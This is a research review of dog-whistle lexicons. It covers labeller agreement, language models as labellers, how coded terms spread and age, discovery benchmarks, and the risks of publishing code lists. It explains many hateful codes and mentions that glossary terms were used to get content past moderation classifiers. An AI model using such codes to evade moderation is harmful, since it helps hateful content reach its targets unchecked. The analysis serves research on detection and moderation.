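For each passage, the fact-checkers recorded the target and one of three levels of severity. "Derogatory" passages are disrespectful but generally don't need to be removed. "Exclusionary" passages call for or imply excluding a vulnerable group, and "dangerous" ones have a reasonable chance of triggering harm. A second fact-checker labelled some of the passages without seeing the first one's labels.

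| Country | Passages | Same severity label | Kappa for severity | Kappa for target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5,109 | 85.9% | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Germany | 4,999 | 68.2% | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| India | 5,008 | 39.6% | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Kenya | 5,181 | 58.1% | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| All | 20,297 | 63.0% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Brazil has the highest share of matching labels and the lowest kappa. About 93% of its passages were derogatory, so two people who chose that label nearly every time would usually match by chance. Across all four countries, the second fact-checker chose the same label for 78% of derogatory passages but only 19% of dangerous ones.

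The task was harder than in most hate-speech datasets because there were no harmless passages, which are the easiest to label. The fact-checkers agreed much better about whom a passage attacked. This result is more encouraging for a dog-whistle lexicon, since decoding a term often means working out its target. But many of these passages named the target openly, so the score doesn't show how well the fact-checkers would agree on the targets of coded passages. In Persian, labellers seem to find it hard to tell open hostility from implied hostility. *ParsHate* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.69 for whether a tweet is hateful and 0.51 for whether the hate is implicit.

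More training in the original rules would not have resolved one disagreement between the Kenyan fact-checkers, which was whether the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin counted as ethnic minorities. The two groups make up about 17% and 13% of the population and held political power at the time. One fact-checker called them minorities because political disputes often set them against everyone else. The other rejected that label because both groups are large and well represented in government. The choice also affected severity, because a passage could count as dangerous only if its target was historically disadvantaged. After several discussions, the fact-checkers agreed on a new category, "large ethnic groups", and relabelled all the passages that might be affected. The new category received 2,273 passages, more than any other target in Kenya.

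Decoding Antisemitism used academic coders who applied a shared guide to whole discussion threads, whereas the fact-checkers chose individual passages from sources they knew. Wang and colleagues point out that a small group with shared training can apply one definition more consistently. That suits a project studying one form of hatred in three languages. But the coders may share any blind spots in the guide, and they are less likely than the fact-checkers to see what circulates in a private Kenyan WhatsApp group. Comparing the two projects' agreement scores would not show which method is better, because identifying an antisemitic idea and grading severity are different tasks.

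### Labels that don't travel

Maronikolakis and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on labels from one country could apply them in another. They used multilingual BERT, a language model already trained on text in many languages. The table shows its scores for recognising dangerous speech, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training data | Score on Indian passages | Score on Kenyan passages |
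|---|---|---|
| India | 81.3 | 6.3 |
| Kenya | 29.0 | 48.8 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 |
| Germany | 0 | 0 |

The model trained on Brazilian passages scored 100 for derogatory speech by labelling everything from the other countries as derogatory, so the scores behave like recall, although the paper calls them F1. The German result is less surprising because only 16 German passages were labelled dangerous, too few for a model to learn from.

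Language differences alone don't explain the failures. The researchers repeated the test using only English passages from India and Kenya. A model trained on the Kenyan passages scored 74.5 on dangerous speech from Kenya but 18.8 on dangerous speech from India. Its training passages were about Kenyan politicians, ethnic groups and disputes. Models have improved much since 2022, so current ones would probably transfer better, but labels from Kenyan experts would still contain little information about which groups are in conflict in India.

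### Can a language model replace an expert?

Experts are scarce, and a model can label thousands of posts in the time a person takes to read a few. De Kock and colleagues tested seven models on English-language vocabulary from the forums Incels and Stormfront. Their experts were doctoral researchers in sociology who specialise in these groups. They judged each word by whether seeing someone use it in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think that person belonged to the group.

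The best model, Llama 3.3, had an F1 of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront when measured against the experts' labels. Part of the difference comes from how Incels users build words. Of the 1,401 terms the expert accepted for that forum, 570 contained one of a few common pieces, such as "maxx" or "cel". Without those terms, the best score for Incels fell to 71.0%. A model can recognise "gymcel" as forum slang from its form alone, but it can't identify dog whistles this way because they look like ordinary words.

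The pattern was similar for definitions. With full instructions and ten example posts, Llama defined 90.3% of the Incels terms correctly but only 73.5% of the Stormfront terms. Stormfront users rely more on symbols and acronyms, whose meaning may not be clear from the surrounding text. Examples can also mislead. "Apache" can refer to a transphobic meme, but all ten posts the model received for it were about actual helicopters.

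The comparison assumes the expert is right. After a short pilot, only one person labelled each forum's list, so a model would have lost points for correctly identifying a meaning the expert had missed. The researchers also acknowledge that their experts may know recent terms better than older ones. With a second expert labelling each list, they could have checked whether the models disagreed with people more than people disagreed with each other.

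In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and a small version of Llama on a related task: deciding whether English-language reports of events in the United States described antisemitism. The models read descriptions of incidents rather than coded posts, though some of the incidents involved coded messages.

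GPT-4o recognised 94% of the incidents in one monitoring organisation's database and 98% of those in another's, and it raised no false alarms on invented reports of harmless Jewish events. But those events, such as a Passover meal or a folk dance class, are easy to tell apart from vandalism or threats. Of 224 real articles from student newspapers, 19 described an antisemitic incident. The model found 10 of them, and only 27% of the articles it flagged described an incident. An unaided model would have given a very misleading count of incidents on these campuses.

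GPT-4o did better on the more coded material when the prompt defined each category. Its F1 for historical antisemitic tropes rose from 62% to 75%. In one report, someone had chalked "Ye was Right" on a university path, a reference to antisemitic remarks by the rapper Kanye West. GPT-4o connected the slogan with older stereotypes about Jews only when it had the definitions.

In both studies, the models did better when people who knew the subject supplied instructions or definitions. This supports using a model to apply an expert's knowledge to more text, with the expert checking a sample, more than it supports doing without the expert. Halevy and colleagues similarly recommend using models to find articles for people to review. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might make fewer mistakes.

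The evidence is even thinner outside English. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) notes that research on models as hate-speech labellers typically covers a single language. In a separate experiment, De Kock and colleagues trained a smaller model on posts from the two forums and tested it on radical content, including some in French. The extra training helped less in French than in English, probably because the forum posts were mostly in English. For Persian, Gemini's labels matched those of native speakers fairly well, but only for broad categories of harmful speech. A team working in another language would need to compare the model's labels with those of its own experts before relying on them.

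### When labellers disagree

A dog whistle works because two audiences understand it differently, so some disagreement between labellers from both audiences is a sign that the term is working as intended. The Swedish replacement survey is an example of this approach. In it, 35% of responses gave the covert meaning of "remigration", which is more informative than a single label would be.

Munir and colleagues tried to bring out such differences. Before labelling, some participants talked briefly with a chatbot about their own experience of the topic. The chatbot turned their answers into a first-person account that they could reread while they worked. These participants gave higher harm ratings than people who went straight to labelling (an average of 3.12 against 2.78 on a five-point scale) and agreed less with each other (an alpha of 0.07 against 0.11). Both alpha values are very low because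 the researchers had written the posts to divide readers.

The researchers regard the lower agreement as a success if the aim is to record a range of interpretations, and as a failure if everyone is supposed to apply the same rule. The conversation might have encouraged people to look for harm. The researchers think the wider spread of ratings makes this less likely, but no independent evidence showed that the additional interpretations were better informed. A personal memory can help someone recognise a real code or lead them to see one that isn't there.

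Disagreement is easier to interpret if labellers answer separate questions. Neo-Nazis use 88 to mean "Heil Hitler", and a labeller who says they don't is factually wrong. A particular person wearing an 88 sweatshirt either meant it that way or didn't, but labellers may be unable to find out which. How much harm the sweatshirt does can vary from one viewer to another. With a single label for "coded hate", nobody can tell whether two labellers disagree about the code's meaning, the speaker's intention or the harm.

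Moderators have to remove a post, restrict it or leave it alone, and users can reasonably expect similar posts to get similar treatment. Wang and colleagues accept that a single label makes sense when labellers are applying a fixed rule. But in XtremeSpeech, a written rule was not enough to make labellers agree. When one fact-checker put a passage in a category that called for removal, the second did the same only 46% of the time.

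Moderators can make a firm decision without discarding the individual labels. Suppose two of six labellers, both local experts, see a covert threat in a post. A platform could send the post for review because of those two labels but require four before deleting it. A tool like Uli, which hides posts only from its user, could hide the post after one such label. None of these thresholds can be applied if the dataset records only the majority label.

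### Safety and pay

Labelling this material can be distressing, and for some people it is dangerous. Wang and colleagues reviewed 135 datasets and found only nine papers that discussed the well-being of labellers, participants or researchers. Measures in those papers included mental-health support, regular check-ins and letting people leave at any time. De Kock and colleagues worked only with labellers who had a plan covering both mental health and personal safety. Mental-health support would not have protected the South Sudanese survey respondents, who could have been in danger if they had reported who was using inflammatory terms.

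Pay also varied. Silent Signals paid its crowd workers $15 an hour, and the participants in the chatbot experiment received 15 to 20 Canadian dollars. The experts on extremist forums earned $37 an hour. Chance and colleagues gave each person a $45 gift card for completing the slur task and another $15 for an interview.

The XtremeSpeech fact-checkers received €1.50 for each passage they supplied and €1 for each one they relabelled. At €1.50 per passage, the original collection would have cost about €30,000. Paying by the passage makes a budget easy to plan, but it rewards speed, because a fact-checker earns no more for a coded post that takes half an hour to understand than for an open insult.

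## How quickly do code lists go out of date?

A code list goes out of date when its terms stop working as codes or when people adopt new codes it doesn't include. Missing new codes seems to be the bigger problem, because several well-studied dog whistles have lasted for decades. Nobody appears to have measured how long a whole list stays useful.

### The life cycle of a dog whistle

In *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* (2024), Asad Sayeed and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg describe an idealized life cycle in which a dog whistle rises and then declines. They assess its usefulness to the speaker by its sensitivity and specificity, terms also used in medical testing. A dog whistle is sensitive if most of the in-group recognizes the covert meaning, and specific if few other people do.

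Suppose (with invented numbers) that 10% of the in-group and almost nobody else understand a new code. A politician can use it safely but gains little. A few years later, 80% of the in-group and 5% of everyone else understand it, and the code is most useful. Once 60% of everyone else understands it, the politician can no longer convincingly claim to have meant only the literal sense. The model also includes "hostile" out-groups, presumably opponents who would expose a code if they recognised it.

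### Two terms with long histories

The name "Willie Horton" seems to have declined as a dog whistle within a few years. Mendelsohn and colleagues searched speeches in the US Congress from 1920 to 2020 for the racial terms in their glossary. For some of the terms, they also measured how liberal or conservative the speakers were, using a score based on their votes. In 1988, when the campaign advertisement about Horton ran, the speakers who mentioned him were extremely conservative on average. The average soon became much more liberal, after critics had called the advertisement racist. The researchers conclude that the name had stopped working as a dog whistle.

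However, their search counted every mention, whatever the speaker meant. Liberals probably brought up Horton to criticise the advertisement, which would have shifted the average even if some conservatives kept using the name as before. The result fits the life cycle model, but it doesn't measure how many voters recognised the coded meaning.

Other terms changed at different times. Speakers who used "property rights" became increasingly conservative from the 1960s, while those who used "welfare reform" showed no such change until the 1990s. Someone compiling a list in 1985 would have had good reason to include "property rights" but not "welfare reform".

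The share of speeches with racial dog whistles rose after the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, kept rising until the 1990s, and has fluctuated at a high level since then. Part of this rise could come from the glossary itself, which relies heavily on recent sources and may omit codes that politicians used in the 1920s and later abandoned. Mendelsohn and colleagues present the trend only as a sign that their glossary can reproduce a pattern historians had already described.

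The Swedish term *kulturberikare* ("culture enricher") has lasted much longer than "Willie Horton" did. It is a sarcastic name for an immigrant, with the same irony as the verb "enrich". Mathilda Åkerlund followed the term across the Swedish-language internet over two decades. According to Boholm and colleagues, she found that the forum Flashback was a gateway for far-right language to reach a wider public.

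In 2005, a Flashback user wrote sarcastically about an "enricher" who "enriches a native". In the Gothenburg group's 2021 survey, only 13% of responses for "enrich" showed the covert meaning. A code can therefore be at least 16 years old and still unfamiliar to most people, so an entry's age is a poor guide to whether the code still works.

### Measuring change on two Swedish forums

The Gothenburg group compares Flashback, where anti-immigrant views are common, with Familjeliv ("Family Life"), which is mainly about parenting but also has political discussions. "Culture enricher" appears 6,133 times in the Flashback data for 2000 to 2022 and 202 times in the Familjeliv data, which start in 2003.

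Boholm and Sayeed (2023) tested whether seven expressions changed meaning at the same rate on both forums. They represented the contexts of each expression in each year as a vector, or set of coordinates. They then measured how much the meaning had changed by the distance between an expression's vectors for two consecutive years.

A rare word can appear to change because each year has only a few examples of it. To correct for this, the researchers mixed the posts from two years, split them randomly in half and measured the distance between the halves. They repeated this ten times to estimate how much change to expect by chance. They ran five versions of the test, with and without the correction and with different ways of building the vectors. The rates of change differed between the forums in all five.

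With one type of vector, the correction reduced the difference between the forums from 0.75 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The three ways of modelling change also often gave different dates for when the expressions had changed, with correlations from −0.31 to 0.60. If a dictionary used this approach to decide when to revise an entry, the timing would depend on the method chosen.

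Words can also change for reasons unrelated to their covert meaning. In 2024, Boholm and colleagues therefore looked at whether four terms had moved between their covert and literal meanings on Flashback. They used the survey answers to represent both meanings, then calculated how close each term was to its covert meaning relative to both:

covert similarity / (covert similarity + literal similarity)

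For example, if the two similarities were 0.6 and 0.4 one year and both were 0.5 the next, the ratio would fall by 0.1, from 0.6 to 0.5. With the best language model, the frequency of the terms and changes in this ratio together explained 81% of the variation in how far the terms moved from year to year. The figure was about 43% with two other language models, and between 7% and 25% with older word-vector methods.

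The 81% is impressive, but the method produces some of the link. The researchers calculated the ratio and the overall movement from the same yearly vectors, so a term whose vector stayed the same could not change on either measure. Running the same analysis on ordinary words would show how much of the link is specific to dog whistles. The researchers also used only the size of each change, not its direction, so the main result doesn't distinguish a code that is becoming established from one that is fading.

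The survey answers also come from early 2021, while the posts go back to 2000. If Flashback users gave one of the terms a completely new covert meaning in 2023, this method would probably miss it, because it tracks meanings that the survey recorded. Somebody would have to repeat the survey to keep the lexicon current.

### Does one forum follow the other?

In 2025, Boholm and colleagues used quarterly data from 2010 to 2024 to test whether changes on Flashback came before changes on Familjeliv. They measured a term's "intensity", which is how similar its contexts are to the covert answers from the survey:

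intensity = 1 − arccos(similarity) / π

The similarity runs from −1 to 1, and the formula converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. For a similarity of 0.5, the arccosine is π/3. Dividing by π gives 0.33, and subtracting that from 1 gives an intensity of 0.67. A similarity of 0 gives an intensity of 0.5, so an intensity of 0.67 doesn't mean that two-thirds of the posts were coded.

The researchers then tested whether past changes on one forum helped predict changes on the other, beyond what the second forum's own history could. Statisticians call this Granger causality, although it doesn't prove that one change caused the other.

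| Term | Uses on Flashback | Uses on Familjeliv | Did Flashback help predict Familjeliv? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Enrich" | 20,023 | 1,134 | Yes |
| "Remigration" | 12,339 | 289 | Yes |
| "Globalist" | 31,672 | 122 | No clear evidence |

For "enrich" and "remigration", changes on Flashback helped predict changes on Familjeliv three to nine months later. Changes on Familjeliv did not predict later changes on Flashback for any of the terms. The researchers suggest that Familjeliv users may already have been avoiding "globalist" because they associated it with antisemitic conspiracy theories. If so, the term would be further along in its life cycle than the other two.

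Three terms are too few to establish a general rule, and two of them have little data. "Globalist" appeared on Familjeliv only about twice per quarter on average, and not at all in some quarters. The researchers filled the gaps with either the average intensity or the most recent value. Both methods gave the same overall result for "remigration", but the researchers still advise caution about it. The strongest evidence comes from "enrich", which had almost no gaps.

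Even for "enrich", people might not have carried the usage from one forum to the other. Users of both forums could have been reacting to the same election or refugee crisis, with Flashback users reacting sooner. The researchers can't reliably trace individuals between the forums because people post under pseudonyms.

Intensity also rose and fell repeatedly around a baseline, so a lexicographer who removed a term after one quiet quarter might have to put it back a few months later.

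Boholm and colleagues continued this work in a 2026 study. Sayeed said in a talk that the group eventually aims to detect dog-whistle patterns on social media retrospectively. That would help to date codes in a lexicon but wouldn't necessarily give early warning of new ones.

### From fringe forums to larger platforms

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, published *Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026) in August 2026, an analysis of how vocabulary spreads from fringe forums. The title refers to a process in which a term enters mainstream use but keeps its extreme meaning for the in-group. The examples come from a study of online antisemitism in the United States that used about 305,000 posts from more than 15 platforms.

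Some terms are too openly hateful to spread this way. Antisemitic compounds that end in a homophobic slur stayed mostly on the forum 4chan, where nearly three-quarters of their uses appeared. "Gorillion", an invented number that mocks the six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, is harder for outsiders to recognise. Its use on forums stayed roughly flat for years, then its use on X rose sharply from October 2023, as the war in Gaza began.

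"Goyslop" spread further. It combines "goy", a word for a non-Jew, with "slop", and originally referred to a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites use processed food to weaken everyone else. Until the end of 2023, people used it almost exclusively on forums. In late 2025 it spread rapidly on X and other large platforms, partly through health and wellness influencers, one of whom used it in 37 videos in six months.

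Many newer users apparently use the word just to mean junk food, while others still mean the conspiracy theory. A candidate for governor of Florida used it for school cafeteria food, first claimed not to know what it meant, and then said it was funny. The candidate has denied being antisemitic. An entry that gave only the original meaning would lead moderators to misread many recent posts.

Incels used the suffix "-maxxing" in words such as "looksmaxxing", and influencers later turned it into ordinary self-improvement slang. Extremists have since attached it to antisemitic words. A list of complete words would miss each new combination. Searching for the suffix would find them, but also many harmless posts.

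Benzoni argues that blocklists can't keep up because the next term is already spreading by the time moderators flag the current one. But "gorillion" and "goyslop" circulated on forums for years before they became common elsewhere, so someone reading those forums could have listed both in time. It would have been harder to pick them out from the other new terms, most of which, according to Benzoni, die out.

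The analysis gives no figure for how many terms die out. Its dataset couldn't easily provide one, because the researchers collected posts by searching for about 1,000 keywords they already knew. Only 30–50% of the posts that matched a keyword were relevant, so they used a language model to sort them. The comparisons between platforms are also approximate, because some platforms gave researchers much better access to posts than others did.

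### Can software find the new terms?

FETCH!, the discovery benchmark by Sasse and colleagues, tests whether software can update a list automatically. The system starts with a fifth of the known dog whistles as seed terms, and the researchers tested this on three collections of posts:

- The Reddit collection is the 16,000 or so passages in Silent Signals.
- The Gab collection has about 300,000 posts from a social network popular with the far right.
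- The Twitter collection has 7 million tweets from 2017 to 2022, of which 1 million contain a term from the glossary.

The Twitter collection is meant to be realistic, but the researchers deliberately included many tweets with listed terms. Dog whistles would be much rarer in a random sample, so finding them would probably be harder.

Most of the earlier methods came from research on euphemisms. The simplest, Word2Vec, learns which words appear in similar contexts. The researchers looked up the ten words most similar to each seed term, then the ten most similar to each of those, for up to ten rounds. Other methods hid a seed term in a sentence and used a language model to predict what could fill the gap.

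On Gab, the best earlier method had a precision of 1.64% and a recall of 4.12%. Its F0.5 score, the measure that favours precision, is therefore:

1.25 × 1.64 × 4.12 / (0.25 × 1.64 + 4.12) = 8.45 / 4.53 = 1.86%

According to the paper's text, all the earlier methods scored below 5%, but its results include a score of 5.91% for Word2Vec on Reddit. Either figure would mean that most of the suggestions were wrong.

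Sasse and colleagues then built their own system, EarShot, which converts every post into a vector and stores the vectors in a database. For each post that contains a seed term, it retrieves the post with the most similar vector. The idea is that people use different codes in similar discussions, so a post similar to one about "cosmopolitan" elites might contain another antisemitic code.

In one version of EarShot, a language model reads the retrieved posts and lists any dog whistles. In another version, which takes less compute, a hate-speech classifier or a language model discards posts that seem harmless, and a keyword extractor then picks out important words from the rest. The table shows the version with the best F0.5 on each collection.

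| Collection | Best earlier F0.5 | EarShot F0.5 | EarShot precision | EarShot recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5.91% | 23.29% | 20.31% | 56.30% |
| Gab | 1.86% | 5.70% | 14.81% | 1.65% |
| Twitter | 2.47% | 4.63% | 10.00% | 1.47% |

EarShot clearly improves results on Reddit, where nearly every post contains a dog whistle. On Twitter, EarShot and the best Word2Vec model had the same recall, equivalent to finding about 2 of roughly 140 terms. EarShot scored higher there only because it made fewer wrong suggestions.

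The version in which a language model listed the terms could reach a recall of 60% on Twitter, but its precision was then only 0.94%, so a person would have had to check more than 100 suggestions to find each correct one. That might be acceptable for a well-funded team that updates its list once a year, but probably not for a small group of volunteers.

EarShot also tended to miss the newer codes that an update most needs. It had trouble with "jogger", which racists adopted as a code for Black people in 2020 after Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man, was killed while out running. It more often found older, better-known terms, such as "illegal aliens" on Twitter and "George Soros" on Reddit, though it found a few recent ones. None of the systems found emoji codes such as the glass of milk. On Gab, EarShot mostly returned open slurs, perhaps because the hate-speech classifier had filtered out subtler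 posts.

The benchmark can't fully test whether a system finds new codes, because all its correct answers come from published lists, which the language models may have seen during training. A fairer test would use posts written after a model's training ended and have experts check the codes the model suggests.

The language models in the study were small, with 13 billion parameters at most, and all date from 2024 or earlier. A current model would probably do much better, especially at rejecting wrong suggestions. No newer scores on this benchmark seem to be available, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

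### Updating lists in other languages

Sasse and colleagues tested EarShot only in English. To use it in another language, a team would need a large collection of recent posts, a model that can compare sentences, and either a capable language model or a hate-speech classifier with a keyword extractor. It would also need enough seed terms. Splitting the twelve terms in the Swedish survey as FETCH! does would leave only two or three seeds.

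Some of these tools are easier to replace than others. The Swedish sentence model learned from an English one, using texts that exist in both languages. In the Gothenburg group's 2024 study, a multilingual model that covers 101 languages did about as well as a standard Swedish one. Researchers working in a language without its own sentence model could therefore start with a multilingual one, though it may perform worse if its training data contained little text in that language.

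Hate-speech classifiers are a weaker point, because one that has never seen local codes may discard the posts the team wants to find. Having a language model read all the retrieved posts removes the need for this filter but costs more and produces more false alarms. Keyword extraction also depends on the language. Swedish writers, for example, can attach a code to another word, as in *globalistelit* ("globalist elite").

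The posts may be the hardest part to obtain. Sweden's national language bank gives researchers more than 20 years of posts from Flashback, a forum where codes develop. Few other languages are likely to have a comparable archive, and a code that spreads through private WhatsApp groups would not appear in a public one.

A team with archives of two forums could also look for words that change meaning in one community but not in the other. Boholm and Sayeed suggest that such words may be emerging dog whistles. Their method requires no seed terms or hate-speech classifier, but they tested it only on known dog whistles and warn that a change of this kind is not enough to identify one. Many hobbies and professions also give ordinary words new meanings, so a local expert would have to check the results.

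### Dead codes and well-known ones

A code is dead when people no longer use it with its covert meaning. A code that most people understand may still be in regular use, and moderators need to know about it. For example, commentators have explained the racial meaning of "inner city" for decades, but when the Republican congressman Paul Ryan said in 2014 that men "in our inner cities" were not working, some listeners heard only a remark about a place.

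Exposure does less damage to a code if the innocent meaning remains common. Oxford University Press gives the example of "Save the Children", which followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory use on T-shirts and in hashtags. It is also the name of a well-known charity. No matter how many articles explain the code, someone wearing the slogan can still plausibly claim to support the charity. "Willie Horton" protected speakers less, because they had little reason to mention the name except to refer to the crime and the advertisement.

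A rarely used code isn't necessarily dead. "Gorillion" would have looked like a minor forum term in early 2023, and deleting it from a list then would have been a mistake. Frequency counts alone can't show whether a code is out of date, because a code may be common even though its covert meaning is well known, and a rare one may only be dormant. A replacement survey can show how many people understand the covert meaning, and a sample of recent posts can show whether anyone still uses the term.

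Codes are worth keeping in a lexicon even after they fall out of use, because researchers need them to understand old speeches and posts. The entry could record when the covert use ended, so that a moderation system can ignore the term. The English glossary's dated examples show that a code was in use at a particular time, but not when that use ended.

### How long does a list stay useful?

To measure a list's useful life, researchers would need to track over several years both the share of its terms that people still use as codes and the share of current codes that it includes. Suppose a list includes all 100 codes in use when it is published. Three years later, 90 of them are still in use, but people have adopted 60 new ones. The list is still 90% current, but it covers only 60% of the 150 codes in use.

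No published study seems to have tracked both figures, but the available evidence suggests that coverage falls faster than the share of working terms, as in this example. "Inner city" and "culture enricher" have lasted for decades, and all three coded terms among the main entries of the 2016 South Sudanese lexicon were still in the 2019 edition. Mendelsohn and colleagues intended their English glossary to be a "living" resource, but it has not grown since 2023, so it probably lacks terms that became prominent later.

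This evidence probably makes codes look more durable than they are, because researchers tend to study terms that have lasted long enough to attract attention. Durability may also depend on the type of code. Oxford University Press notes that anti-vaccination groups use carrot, cake and pizza emojis to avoid moderation. These groups could easily switch to other emojis if platforms started removing those. "Law and order" would be harder to replace because its literal meaning also appeals to voters.

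The leader of the Decoding Hate project expects coded vocabulary to change within months. That may be true of emojis and forum slang, but many political phrases last longer. Maintainers might check online slang every few months and political phrases before each election, with an extra check after events such as the start of a war. Each entry would also need the date of its last check, so that readers could tell whether its meaning had been confirmed recently or the entry had just been left unchanged.

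## What are the risks of publishing code lists?

An up-to-date code list is useful to moderators and teachers, but also to censors, trolls and anyone looking for a reason to accuse somebody. When Mendelsohn and colleagues put their English glossary online, they warned that readers could misunderstand it, that it may leave out some groups, that its examples could expose the people quoted, and that governments could use similar tools against their critics. There is good evidence for some of the harms people associate with code lists, while others are still only fears.

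### False accusations

Mendelsohn and colleagues caution that most terms in the glossary also have a harmless literal meaning, which may be more common than the covert one. For example, antisemites use "bankers" to mean Jews, but most people who use the word mean people who work in banking. Someone who treats a listed term as proof of the covert meaning will accuse innocent people.

Even an accurate filter will flag mostly innocent posts if coded uses are rare. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 10,000 posts contain a listed term, 1 in 100 uses it as a code, and the filter classifies 90% of both coded and innocent posts correctly. It will flag 90 coded posts and 990 innocent ones.

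| | Coded posts | Innocent posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flags, about 8%, are correct. For half of them to be correct, the filter would have to classify 99.1% of the innocent posts correctly. If 1 use in 10 were coded, half the flags would be correct with no change to the filter. A platform therefore can't judge a filter by its accuracy without knowing how often people use each term as a code.

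A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. A reviewer who was also right 90% of the time would keep 81 of the coded posts and 99 of the innocent ones, so 45% of the remaining flags would be correct. Repeating the check with the same model helps less, because it may misread the same post each time. Kruk and colleagues had GPT-4 sort every passage three times, but some innocent posts still got into Silent Signals. One says that Iowa has "been blue" in recent elections, meaning it voted for the Democrats. The dataset labels this as an antisemitic code for Jews.

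Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested the public word list HurtLex as a filter. They flagged any test statement that contained a HurtLex term, after removing very common words such as "people". The harmless statements deliberately resembled hateful ones, for example by quoting hate speech to criticise it. The hateful statements were implicit and contained no slurs. The table shows six of the eleven languages.

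| Language | Harmless statements flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Mandarin | 41.5% | 54.3% |
| German | 30.6% | 83.4% |
| Polish | 13.6% | 85.0% |
| Arabic | 4.3% | 100% |
| Hindi (in Latin script) | 0% | 100% |

In English, the filter flagged harmless statements more often than hateful ones. It raised few false alarms in Arabic only because it matched very little, and none in Hindi because the list uses a different script from the test. HurtLex is a list of insults, and the harmless statements in the test look more like hate speech than ordinary posts do, so the figures don't show how often a dog-whistle list would cause false alarms in everyday use. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems, so they have a commercial interest in word lists failing, but they used public data and openly available tools, so others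 can repeat the test.

Automatically matching posts against a code list carries a proven risk of false accusations. A list does less damage if people use it to decide which posts to read closely.

### Silencing the people a list should protect

Some dog whistles, such as "goy" and "baby mama", started as words used by the group they target. A filter that flags these words may silence Jewish and Black speakers. Mendelsohn and colleagues expect the same kind of bias that researchers have already found in hate-speech detection. Sabadin and colleagues describe two examples of that earlier bias. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled offensive. In the original HateCheck tests, four systems correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless statements containing reclaimed slurs. Nobody seems to have measured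 this bias for dog-whistle lists.

A list can also cause harm when someone reuses it for a different purpose. One public list of "bad" words was meant to keep them out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. The creators of C4, a large collection of web text for training language models, later used it to remove every page that contained a listed word. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that pages mentioning sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In samples of the removed pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were harmless.

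### Use by censors

Mendelsohn and colleagues also point out that people use coded language to escape censorship, and that marginalized groups use it for their own safety. Russian writers under the tsars called such writing "Aesopian language", after Aesop's fables. In China, "535" stands for 35 May, meaning 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. This example comes from Radio Free Asia's *China's Weibo bans sound-alike expressions used to evade censorship of banned words*, a report on Weibo's July 2022 campaign against puns and deliberate "typos".

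China's internet regulator began a wider campaign in October 2024. *China*, a statement from the writers' organization PEN International, describes the targets as euphemisms, puns and codewords that people use to get around censorship. According to China Digital Times, a US-based site that tracks Chinese censorship, many users who commented on the announcement blamed the censors and large platforms.

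Chinese censors don't depend on academic lexicons. Citizen Lab's *Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games* (2017) explains that game companies have to submit lists of blocked keywords to regulators. VICE World News' *‘Adolf Xitler’ Among 500 Banned Nicknames for China’s President* describes a document leaked from the social media app Xiaohongshu, though VICE could not verify it. According to the document, the app's moderators identified 564 nicknames and sensitive terms for Xi Jinping in two months of 2020. They also took keywords from deleted posts and searched for them again.

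Keyword lists do circulate, though. Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and Ruan (2018), in *The effect of information controls on developers in China*, found 1,054 Chinese blocklists on the code-sharing site GitHub, about half of them duplicates. Together they contained about 215,000 different keywords, and the most common included sexual terms and references to Tibetan independence and the banned religious group Falun Gong. Apart from the duplicates, the lists overlapped little, so developers don't seem to have copied them all from one source.

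According to Lantern's machine-generated summary of *Measuring Decentralization of Chinese Keyword Censorship via Mobile Games* (Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata, 2017), formatting errors suggest that game developers copied keyword lists from each other. Some of these errors go back to a list from the messaging service QQ that leaked in 2004. This shows that a leaked list can stay in use for years, but not that censors adopt researchers' lists, because the QQ list was already a censor's list.

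The methods behind newer lexicons may be more useful to censors than the lists themselves. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked dataset of 133,000 items used to instruct AI models how to classify sensitive content. According to TechCrunch, the models must flag political satire, including historical analogies about current leaders. Chinese hate-speech researchers want models to recognise that a reference to the ancient emperor Ran Min can be racist. A model trained to decode such references might also recognise when an emperor's name is used to criticise the government.

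I found no documented case of a censor using a dog-whistle lexicon.

Published lists can also help people who live under censorship. Citizen Lab combined 13 Chinese keyword lists, totaling 9,054 terms, into one public file for researchers. China Digital Times archives and translates coded expressions in its Grass-Mud Horse Lexicon. Language Log's *Typos as a means for circumventing censorship* explains that the lexicon is named after a pun on an obscenity. An essay in China Books Review expresses the hope that such words will become part of a lasting record of dissent. Censors can read the lexicon too, but it reveals little to them about terms that are already on blocklists.

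### Teaching codes and prompting new ones

A glossary could teach new members of an extremist group to talk like the others. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), a study of coded language on TikTok and Bluesky, warns that detailed explanations can help people copy or extend ways of evading moderation. Nobody seems to have measured how many recruits learn codes from published lists. Most recruits can already learn them from forums, and much of the English glossary came from public articles and wikis. The risk is probably greater when researchers are the first to explain a closed group's code.

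There is better evidence that a list can help someone fool software. In both the Perspective and DogBench tests, researchers used glossary terms to get past safeguards. They were looking for weaknesses to fix, but a troll could follow the same steps.

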